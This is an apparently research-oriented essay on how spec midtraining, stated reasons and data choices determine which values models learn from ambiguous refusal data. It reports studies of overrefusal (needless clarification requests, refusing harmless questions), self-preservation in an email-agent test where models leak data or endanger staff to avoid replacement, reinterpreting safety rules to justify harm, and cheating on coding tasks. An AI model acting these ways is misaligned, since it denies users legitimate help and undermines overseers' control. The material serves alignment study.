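In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Llama 3.1 8B models on the same chat transcripts, in which an assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences fit someone who values affordable things, someone who favors American culture, or someone who has tastes in cheese and no wider value.

The two models differed only in their earlier training. AI developers often write a document, called a model spec or a constitution, describing how their models should behave. Li and colleagues wrote two specs, one attributing the cheese preferences to affordability and the other to pro-America values. They then generated varied documents discussing each spec and trained one model on each set before the fine-tuning. They call this step *model spec midtraining* because it comes between pretraining, when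 a model learns to predict ordinary text, and fine-tuning.

After the same training on cheese transcripts, the first model consistently preferred more affordable options in art, transportation and fashion. The second took more pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions. None of these subjects appeared in the transcripts.

Li and colleagues also trained models on the documents and general instructions, but not on the cheese transcripts. These models showed the intended value less strongly on new subjects. Although the transcripts fit both values, they therefore strengthened whichever one the documents had described.

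### What the documents change

Affordability and pro-America values explain every cheese transcript equally well, whatever else the model has trained on. Training on the documents changes the model's inductive bias, and therefore which of these values it adopts.

Demonstrations can strengthen a value without favoring it over a competing one, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a learner considers three explanations for someone's cheese choices. Under the first two, the person always picks the demonstrated cheese, and under the third, the person has no preference and picks it half the time. Documents about affordability have already made the first explanation nine times as likely as the second.

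| Explanation | After the documents | After ten cheese choices |
|---|---|---|
| Values affordability | 45% | 90% |
| Favors America | 5% | 10% |
| No preference | 50% | 0.1% |

The ten choices nearly eliminate the third explanation, so the first two hold almost all the probability. The documents set the ratio between those two at nine to one, and another thousand choices would not change it. This calculation reproduces the pattern in the experiment, although training a network is not literally the same calculation.

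The documents add information from outside the demonstrations, so Skalse and colleagues' result that processing a dataset can't make it less ambiguous doesn't apply here. That information is only as reliable as the developer's account of the reasons. Li and colleagues could produce either value from the same transcripts, so the value a model adopts isn't evidence of what the original demonstrator cared about.

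### From cheese to company email

Li and colleagues next applied the method to a safety problem. In their tests, a model works as a company's email agent and discovers that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data or endangering an employee.

The spec for this experiment explained how fear of termination can distort judgment, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were single-exchange conversations, with no email or other tools. A model could fit them by talking sensibly about its own replacement without behaving any better when it controlled an email account.

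The table shows how often two Qwen models took harmful actions. The middle row is a baseline modeled on *deliberative alignment*, in which the fine-tuning examples include written reasoning about the spec.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Combining midtraining with fine-tuning worked much better than using either alone. Midtraining also reduced the fine-tuning data needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and the type of example.

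The advantage over deliberative alignment may not last with more fine-tuning data. When Li and colleagues used as many as 80,000 examples, deliberative alignment caught up on Qwen3-32B, with both methods near zero. That makes sense if the problem is ambiguity, because written reasoning can include the reason a response is right. Bare refusals don't include that reason, so we shouldn't expect adding more of them to have the same effect.

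### Rules, reasons and subrules

Li and colleagues wrote and compared three specs with the same five core rules. One stated only the rules, another added the reasons for them, and the third divided them into many subrules. The two longer specs were the same length, and the amount of training data was the same for all three.

Both additions reduced harmful actions in the email tests. They also reduced *policy misuse*, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action.

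| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

In the running example, a subrule might extend the refusal about blowing up a house to sheds and bridges. A reason, such as protecting people from explosions, also covers buildings that nobody listed and implies that the balloon question is fine. Subrules can cover the balloon too, but only if someone thinks to write one for it.

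Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found that changing the reasons had much less effect. Their experiment is closer to refusals because one of its five rules was to avoid harm. They trained models on three constitutions with the same five rules. The first gave no reason for the rules, the second said they applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third based them on American interests. After further training that rewarded breaking the rules, the models differed little on tests of misalignment and honesty.

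The two results may be compatible. Khursheed and colleagues tested how well the rules survived opposing rewards, whereas Li and colleagues tested how far the rules extended to new situations. The reasons also differed. An appeal to American interests gives a model less guidance about which requests are harmful than an explanation of how people get hurt does.

### When a few examples contradict the documents

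The cheese transcripts were perfectly ambiguous, but real training data rarely are. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a small share of the examples favors one motive.

Researchers invented a world in which the model assigns trading runs to crews. One motive is to follow a charter, which requires the model to check whether crews are qualified and then favor those that have had the fewest runs. The other is to maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers trained models on documents describing one of these motives, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same choice of crew. In a second version, 2% of the assignments fit only the motive that the documents had not described.

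The table gives the results for GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on new assignments where the motives disagreed.

| Motive in the documents | Followed it after fully ambiguous examples | Followed it after 2% opposing examples |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

The first column of results confirms the cheese experiment's finding in a larger model. The second shows that 164 examples could undo training on 190 million tokens (words or word fragments) of documents.

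This is less surprising if the documents act as a prior. The 8,028 ambiguous assignments contain no evidence about which motive is right, so all the evidence comes from the other 164. Suppose the documents make the charter nine times as likely as profit, and each opposing example is nine times as likely under profit as under the charter. One opposing example makes the two motives equally likely, and a second makes profit nine times as likely. By this reasoning, 164 should be more than enough to outweigh the documents. But the profit-trained model fell only to 46%, which shows that real training doesn't follow this calculation exactly, perhaps because profit-seeking was already familiar from pretraining.

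The models also behaved more like a weighted average of the two motives than a simple switch from one to the other, much like the mixtures of "avoid harm" and "avoid blame" described earlier. After the 2% training, the model with charter documents became much less likely to follow the charter as the charter's crew grew more expensive.

In a refusal dataset, the equivalent of an opposing example would be a mistaken refusal of a harmless prompt. A dataset's makers might write excellent documents about preventing harm, then include a few hundred refusals of harmless questions about balloons or painkillers. The trading experiment's result suggests that those refusals could matter more than the documents.

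Baines and colleagues also tested rules that appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning. This time, all the fine-tuning examples followed the charter, but they left out two of its seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the missing clauses 53% of the time if it had trained on the documents and 19% if it hadn't. For a 27B version of Gemma, the figures were 37% and 26%. Both models followed the demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, with or without the documents.

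In a second setting, which used invented rules for a programming language, compliance with the undemonstrated rules fell during fine-tuning. An instruction in a spec to answer harmless questions may therefore have limited effect if the model is then fine-tuned only on refusals.

Most of these results come from one training run per condition. The researchers used public methods, and they expect that leading developers have better ones.

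### Does the value survive later training?

Developers usually train a model further after teaching it a value, often with reinforcement learning on math and code. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested this sequence on three copies of a model similar to the company's o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about fictional AI systems that chose to behave well, another on the same number about systems that behaved badly, and the third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training.

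The three copies still ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions resembling the documents. On more realistic conversations, the copy trained on stories of good behavior and the copy trained on stories of bad behavior scored about the same on most tests. All three copies had similar average scores on tasks where the model acted as an agent. In one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on bad behavior did better than the copy trained on good behavior.

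This is a warning about midtraining in general, but only weak evidence against Li and colleagues' method. The documents described what fictional systems did rather than the reasons behind a spec. The later training also contained no safety demonstrations, so there were no ambiguous examples for the documents to clarify.

The trading experiment raises a similar concern more directly. Charter documents raised charter-following in one Gemma model by 34 percentage points with supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous assignments, but by only 8 points with reinforcement learning on the same task and no written reasoning.

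Even ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a learned value. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) further trained two of the Qwen3-32B models from the email experiment on generic requests. At its worst point, the model without midtraining had lost 88% of its improvement, compared with 39% for the model with midtraining. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap is large enough to suggest that midtraining makes a value more durable, though not permanent.

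Google DeepMind adapted the method to Gemini 3 Flash, a much more capable model than those in the cheese experiment. It midtrained the model on documents describing a set of good traits, then fine-tuned it on conversations that displayed them. The alignment tests included resisting a simulated therapy client's delusions and obeying constraints under pressure to perform. Fine-tuning helped on every test. Midtraining helped on most and often added to the gains from fine-tuning, but the researchers spent weeks on versions that failed or badly damaged the model's other abilities.

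Early versions of the model could list the intended traits without reliably showing them in conversation. Baines and colleagues found a similar gap. Their charter-trained models discussed and endorsed the charter about equally often whether or not the 2% training had reversed their choices. Asking a model what it values is therefore a poor way to find out which reward function it follows.

### How refusals differ from cheese

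The cheese experiment is only an analogy for refusal-only data. In the cheese transcripts, the right response depends on the options, so no fixed response fits every example. But a model can fit refusal-only data perfectly by learning to always refuse, without using any of the reasons in the documents.

Google DeepMind saw a habit of this kind when it tried to teach Gemini when to seek guidance. The researchers wrote examples in which Gemini asked for clarification of vague requests. Every example was reasonable, but the model began asking for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" According to the researchers, when too many examples have the form "if X then Y", a model can fit them by always doing Y. Refusal-only data have this form, with a harmful prompt as X and a refusal as Y. Mixing in ordinary training conversations helped prevent this sort of behavior,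 much as answered requests reduced overrefusal in the experiments described earlier.

The wording of the examples can also determine how far a habit spreads. De la Fuente and Conmy ran a small-scale test of the idea behind *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), that training on the reason for a behavior helps it carry over to new situations. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to put its final answers to math problems in a box. The table shows how often the model then boxed its answers to questions unrelated to math.

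| Sentence added to each training answer | Other answers in a box |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |

The statement in the last row favors the explanation that boxing is a general habit rather than part of doing math. Similarly, the refusal "I never discuss explosions" favors a different reward function from "I won't help anyone get hurt", even if both answer the same prompt.

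The middle row is harder to explain, since the sentence isn't about boxes. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for it. Other filler sentences gave rates of 21.5% or more. The result resembles Kim and Kim's finding that opening each response to a harmful prompt with "Thank you for asking!" made models answer fewer harmless prompts. In both cases, a repeated sentence helped a behavior spread to prompts where it didn't belong. Some of the benefit researchers attribute to stating reasons may therefore come from repetition.

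None of these experiments trains models on different documents and then on identical refusals. To do this, we could train one model on documents saying that assistants refuse in order to protect people, and another on documents saying that they refuse in order to protect their developer from blame. We would then fine-tune both on the same refusals of harmful prompts.

The question about the highest safe dose of a painkiller would distinguish the models, unlike the balloon question, which a model with either value should answer. If the cheese result carries over, the first model should state the dose and the second should send the person to a pharmacist. If both refuse, the habit of refusing has had a stronger effect than the documents.

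### Values that change together

So far we have treated the candidate values as separate alternatives, but training on one value can also change others. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) found in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* that narrow changes to what a model refuses can spread to unrelated topics.

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured such effects across 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They trained four base models on 49 of these values, one at a time, using two training methods. They gave each trained model scenarios in which two values supported different actions.

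Their score is the share of the possible improvement that training achieves. For example, suppose a model acts on honesty in 60% of the relevant scenarios, and training it on fairness raises this to 80%. The improvement is 20 points out of a possible 40, so the score is 0.5. If training makes a model less likely to act on a value, the score is negative.

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these scores before training. When they compared the written descriptions of two values, their predictions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the results. Comparing the network's internal activity worked better. For each value, they recorded how this activity differed between responses that followed the value and responses that opposed it, then checked whether the differences for two values were similar. The best of these methods reached a correlation of 0.45, while the highest possible for any method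 of this type was about 0.89.

A correlation of 0.45 is too weak for reliable forecasts, but it shows that the names we give to values are a poor guide to how they spread. "Avoid harm" and "avoid blame" sound different, yet a network might represent them similarly, so that strengthening one also strengthens the other. Researchers could check for this similarity before any refusal training, but that wouldn't show which value the refusals would teach, because Liu and colleagues chose training examples that clearly favored a particular value.

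Good behavior can also generalize beyond the situations a model was trained on. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, OpenAI researchers Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with realistic conversations that tested 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the model did significantly worse on 3.

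In a stricter test, the added 5% consisted only of conversations about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%.

This looks like the opposite of what happens with refusals, where training on a narrow set of prompts makes models worse on others. But Jagadeesh and colleagues designed their conversations so that good behavior required more than generic helpfulness or blanket refusal. In one health evaluation, a user planned to stop taking a sedative and asked only for calming films. The ordinary model recommended films and suggested checking in with someone if the user felt rough. The model with added training warned that stopping suddenly could cause seizures, urged medical supervision, and still suggested films for someone already on a supervised plan. Many reward functions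 that fit refusals alone would not favor this response over both the ordinary model's response and a flat refusal.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also checked whether the conversations themselves had caused the improvement. They trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the original reward had produced significant gains on seven. The prompts were identical, so the broader improvement came from how the original reward ranked the responses.

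## Which further data would narrow the set of consistent reward functions most?

We can compare kinds of data by counting how many rankings each one rules out. The four responses to the house question can be ranked in 24 ways. If we weight these rankings equally, finding the right one takes log₂ 24 ≈ 4.58 *bits*, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer that rules out half the possibilities.

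The first refusal of the house question cuts the number of consistent rankings from 24 to 6, which provides log₂(24/6) = 2 bits of information, and repeating that refusal adds nothing. Refusing a different harmful prompt provides 2 bits about that prompt. Unless we assume that prompts share some structure, a thousand refusals of different harmful prompts provide 2,000 bits about those prompts but none about the house or balloon questions.

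The table shows what one more example is worth after the demonstrator has refused the house question, if each prompt has its own ranking.

| One more example | Bits about the house question | Bits about the balloon question |
|---|---|---|
| Any further refusal of a harmful prompt | 0 | 0 |
| House question: refusing compared with complying | 0 | 0 |
| House question: complying compared with a partial answer | 1 | 0 |
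| House question: the demonstrator's choice when refusing isn't allowed | 1.58 | 0 |
| Balloon question: a demonstrated answer | 0 | 2 |

Comparing refusing with complying adds nothing because the refusal already shows which is preferred. Ranking all four responses from scratch takes at least five yes-or-no comparisons in the worst case, since four comparisons can distinguish only 2⁴ = 16 of the 24 possible rankings. After a refusal, three comparisons are always enough.

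Counting bits gives the same weight to whether a lecture is better than a partial answer as to whether to give instructions for an explosion, so we also need to consider how much harm a mistake about each would do.

### Finding where refusing becomes right

The least harmful request refused in the dataset is at 0.8 on the harm scale from 0 to 1. Suppose again that the refusal advantage g never falls as harm increases, so that refusing is best above some point and answering is best below it. One demonstration of answering a request at 0.2 would then place that point between 0.2 and 0.8.

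A label at the midpoint, 0.5, then halves the interval, leaving 0.2 to 0.5 if the demonstrator refuses and 0.5 to 0.8 if they answer. After six labels, each at the midpoint of the remaining interval, the interval is 0.6/2⁶ ≈ 0.009 wide. If we had to choose all the prompts in advance, we would need 63 evenly spaced labels to guarantee the same width.

Harmless prompts far from the boundary help less because we can almost predict the response. Suppose that, before we see any answers, the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.8.

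| Position of the next prompt | Chance that the demonstrator answers it | Expected bits about the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (how hurricanes form) | 99% | 0.10 |
| 0.05 (the balloon question) | 94% | 0.34 |
| 0.2 | 75% | 0.81 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.9 (the house question) | 0% | 0 |

The hurricane question is still worth including once, because answering it rules out blanket refusal. But if the demonstrator has answered a prompt at 0.2, thousands of answers at 0.01 add nothing. This may help explain why Xue and colleagues reduced overrefusal more with 248 matched examples than with about 22,000 general ones.

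People are also most likely to mislabel cases near the boundary. A wrong label at 0.5 makes the search permanently discard the half of the interval that contains the true point. If each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, taking the majority of three lowers the chance to 2.8% but requires three times as many labels.

There is no agreed harm scale either. López-Ávila and colleagues avoided needing one by writing harmless counterparts to harmful political requests. When these counterparts were added to the training data, the model refused about 443 fewer harmless prompts across 1,539 new pairs, but answered about 64 more harmful ones. When both kinds of prompt are equally common, this change is worthwhile only if answering a harmful prompt is less than about seven times as bad as refusing a harmless one.

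Refusals near the boundary are also easy to lose. López-Ávila and colleagues had the model write its own refusals, and a single attempt produced no acceptable refusal for 8,009 harmful prompts (19.88% of the total). Discarding those prompts, which may be the hardest, would have left a wider gap between the refusals and the answers. Retrying with stronger instructions reduced the failures to 79.

### Watching the same agent in new situations

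*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity about an agent's reward function. *Representational* ambiguity concerns only the reward's units and zero point, and no experiment can remove it. *Experimental* ambiguity arises because the agent's situation never required it to reveal a preference, and we can remove it by changing the situation.

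Suppose an agent always takes the shortest path through a maze to square x. It may also value square y, but we can't tell while x is close. If we move the walls so that x is far away and y is near, the agent may go to y instead. In one set of simulations, one square was worth 10 points and five others 1 point each. Even the best estimate from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 points on some square.

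If the experimenter can create any situation, two rounds of binary search recover the reward function. The first finds the best and worst outcomes by having the demonstrator choose between pairs. The second scores every other outcome against those two. Suppose refusing the house question scores 1 and complying scores 0. We ask whether the demonstrator prefers a lecture for certain or a lottery with equal chances of refusing and complying. If they choose the lecture, it scores at least 0.5, and we next offer a lottery with a 75% chance of refusing. Seven answers locate the lecture's score to within 0.01.

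These answers reveal the sizes of the gaps between rewards, which error-free rankings don't. Amin and Singh run the searches for all d situations at once, so the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where ε is the allowed error. They also prove that, for an experimenter limited to a fixed list of situations, it is nearly optimal to always pick the one guaranteed to exclude the most reward functions.

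The theorem helps more with the ranking gap than with the coverage gap. Removing "refuse" from the menu for the house question puts the same responses in a new situation, while asking about a balloon introduces new responses whose scores may be unrelated to the old ones. The method would help with both gaps only if the reward depended on consequences shared across prompts, such as injuries and useful answers. We could then vary the risk to learn how the demonstrator weighs an injury against a useful answer, as in the earlier calculation of the penalty H.

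### Combining sources with different blind spots

Skalse and colleagues prove that two *incomparable* data sources together always leave less ambiguity about the reward function than either does alone. Two sources are incomparable if each can distinguish some reward functions that the other can't.

For the house question, a refusal leaves 6 of the 24 rankings. Comparisons that rank complying, partly answering and lecturing alone leave 4, because "refuse" could go in any of four places. Combining the refusal with these comparisons leaves one ranking. Adding comparisons of refusing with each of the other responses instead would still leave 6, because the refusal already shows that refusing ranks first.

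Skalse and colleagues warn that most of the data sources they studied have similar blind spots if the environment stays the same, so they suggest collecting data from several environments, as Amin and Singh do. For a refusal-only dataset, this means changing the prompts and menus matters more than switching from demonstrations to comparisons on the same harmful prompts.

### When finite choices are enough

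Even well-chosen data might not lead to the true reward function. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2020) ask when every preference that fits a list of pairwise choices must approach the true preference as the list grows.

Suppose the options are numbers from 0 to 1 and a person always prefers the larger. However many pairs of positive numbers we ask about, one of those numbers is the smallest. A utility function can start at its maximum at 0, fall to its minimum by that smallest number, and rise back to its maximum at 1. This function fits every answer but rates 0 as highly as 1. Asking about more pairs of positive numbers can move the minimum closer to 0, but a function of this kind will still fit the answers.

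Chambers and colleagues rule out such cases with three conditions:

- The space of options is mathematically well behaved.
- The tested options come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and every pair of them eventually appears.
- The analyst considers only a *closed* class of *locally strict* preferences. "Locally strict" rules out broad regions of indifference, and "closed" means that a sequence of preferences in the class can't approach one outside it.

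In one application, limits on how slowly and how quickly utility can rise are enough to meet the last condition. The upper limit resembles the earlier limit on how fast g can change, so the result again depends heavily on an assumption from outside the data.

A second theorem allows for mistakes, provided that the person picks the better option more than half the time, we draw the options at random, and exact ties almost never occur. As we observe more choices, the preference that contradicts the fewest of them approaches the true one. These results concern rankings, but Chambers, Echenique and Lambert showed in *Preference Identification* (2017) that a utility function that fits the same choices may not approach the person's true utility unless we select it carefully.

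Language-model data meet only some of the conditions behind these results.

| Result | Condition | Do language-model data meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Amin and Singh | The same agent, with one reward function, makes every choice | Rarely, because many people write and label the examples |
| Amin and Singh | The agent always chooses the best option | Only roughly |
| Amin and Singh | The experimenter controls the situation | Yes for prompts and menus, but datasets seldom include lotteries |
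| Skalse and colleagues | Each source reveals something the other can't | Yes, if we add comparisons among responses other than refusal |
| Chambers and colleagues | Tested options come close to every possible option | No, and similar wording doesn't imply similar value |
| Chambers and colleagues | Every pair of tested options eventually appears | No, since most responses appear in only one comparison |
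| Chambers and colleagues | People choose the better option more than half the time | Plausible for careful raters, but a habit of refusing could break it |

Refusal-only data fail the requirement to test every pair in the simplest way, because they never compare two responses other than refusal.

### What the practical options settle

| Added data | What they can settle | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
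| Answers to harmless prompts near the boundary | Where refusing stops being best | Someone has to decide disputed cases |
| Comparisons among responses other than refusal | What to do when the system doesn't refuse | Some of the responses may be dangerous to produce |
| Safe partial answers as demonstrations | Where partial help beats both refusing and complying | Writing them takes expertise |
| Stated reasons for refusing | Which value lies behind the refusals | The reasons may not be sincere |

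For a general assistant, developers should usually collect answers near the boundary first. Most of the requests it receives are harmless, and a reward model can't learn whether to help with a balloon from comparisons among responses to the house question.

A developer can rank the other responses without having anyone write instructions for an explosion. If the developer assumes that complying is the worst response to the house question, only two of the six remaining rankings are possible, and one comparison between a partial answer and a lecture is enough to choose between them. The assumption supplies 1.58 bits of information and the comparison 1 bit. The assumption is a value judgment, but few people would dispute it for this prompt.

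Demonstrations of safe partial answers are most useful for prompts of intermediate harm. Suppose the best response changes from complying to partly answering and then to refusing as harm increases. If the demonstrator complies at a harm level of 0.2, partly answers at 0.5 and refuses at 0.8, the partial answer helps locate both changes, the first between 0.2 and 0.5 and the second between 0.5 and 0.8. A demonstrator who could only comply or refuse would show only one boundary, and the reward model might learn that there is no acceptable response between the two.

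### Can we trust stated reasons?

Stated reasons for refusals can distinguish between values without a separate test prompt for each one. If six values could explain the refusals and are equally likely, a truthful statement of the right one supplies log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits. That statement also has implications for prompts the demonstrations don't cover. Documents that explain reasons can change which value a model adopts from the same demonstrations.

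People's stated reasons may not match their values. A worker might refuse because company policy requires it but write "this could hurt someone" because that sounds better. Skalse and colleagues caution that their results depend on the data being generated the way the learning algorithm assumes, and that real data rarely are. Taking every stated reason at face value is a similar mistake.

This is a good argument against treating stated reasons as proof, but they can still be useful evidence. If people name their true value 70% of the time and otherwise name one of the other five at random, a stated reason provides about 1 bit of information, more than repeating the refusal would.

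Systematic dishonesty is harder to deal with, because if everyone who wants to avoid blame claims to be avoiding harm, collecting more statements won't separate the two groups. Their responses to the painkiller question can, because someone avoiding blame would respond differently from someone avoiding harm. We can therefore use a demonstrator's stated reason to choose the next prompt, then check that reason against their response.

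A mismatch between a refusal and the reason given for it also matters less if the developer wants the system to follow the stated policy rather than copy the workers' private values. The developer would then treat the refusal as the mistake and correct it.

### Choosing the next comparison

Binary search is a simple case of *active learning*, in which the learner uses earlier answers to choose the next question. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes a general rule for reward models, which is to ask the question whose answer should reveal the most about the model's parameters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, extends the idea to choosing whom to ask. For a borderline chemistry question, a chemist's answer may be as informative as several answers from other people.

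The best question depends on what we want to know. Suppose we're 95% sure that refusing scores between 2 and 12 points above complying, and that a partial answer scores between 0.5 points below a lecture and 0.7 above it. The first range is wider, so to reduce overall uncertainty we would ask about refusing and complying. Under the methods in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026), we would ask about the partial answer and the lecture, because we don't yet know which is better. Zhao and Jun point out that a reward model can identify the best response and still misorder the second and third, which is the ranking gap. Their methods needed fewer labels than existing ones on real and synthetic preference data.

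However, misranking two nearly equal options may do very little harm, while the difference between a gap of 2 points and one of 12 could decide whether a small risk of misuse justifies refusing. A developer who cares about such risks should sometimes ask how large a gap is even when it's clear which option is better.

*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) tested several rules for choosing which pair to compare, using simulated rankings of 5 to 25 items, with school assessment in mind. Picking the pair with the most uncertain result worked best when judgments had low or moderate noise. At the highest noise level, a rule designed to spread the items' estimated scores apart recovered the order better.

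Their proof that the estimates converge requires every pair to keep appearing, which selective questioning can prevent. In one test with 15 items, the uncertainty rule compared only 49% of the pairs. Choosing a random pair 20% of the time raised this to 72%. The rankings were about equally accurate either way, so the random choices mainly protect against cases that the simulations didn't include.

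Active selection may not be worth the extra time with real language models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared one such method with random selection on models of up to 7 billion parameters. The method brought little or no improvement in how often judges preferred the trained model's responses, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that a model's own responses are already varied enough for random pairs to be informative.

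That explanation wouldn't hold for a model that nearly always refuses. If it refuses 95% of the time and we sample two independent responses, only one pair in 400 contains no refusals. Even with eight samples per prompt, 94% of prompts would yield no such pair, so a clever selection rule would have very few pairs to choose from. Changing what the model generates would help more, for example by asking it for a safe partial answer and a lecture for each harmful prompt.
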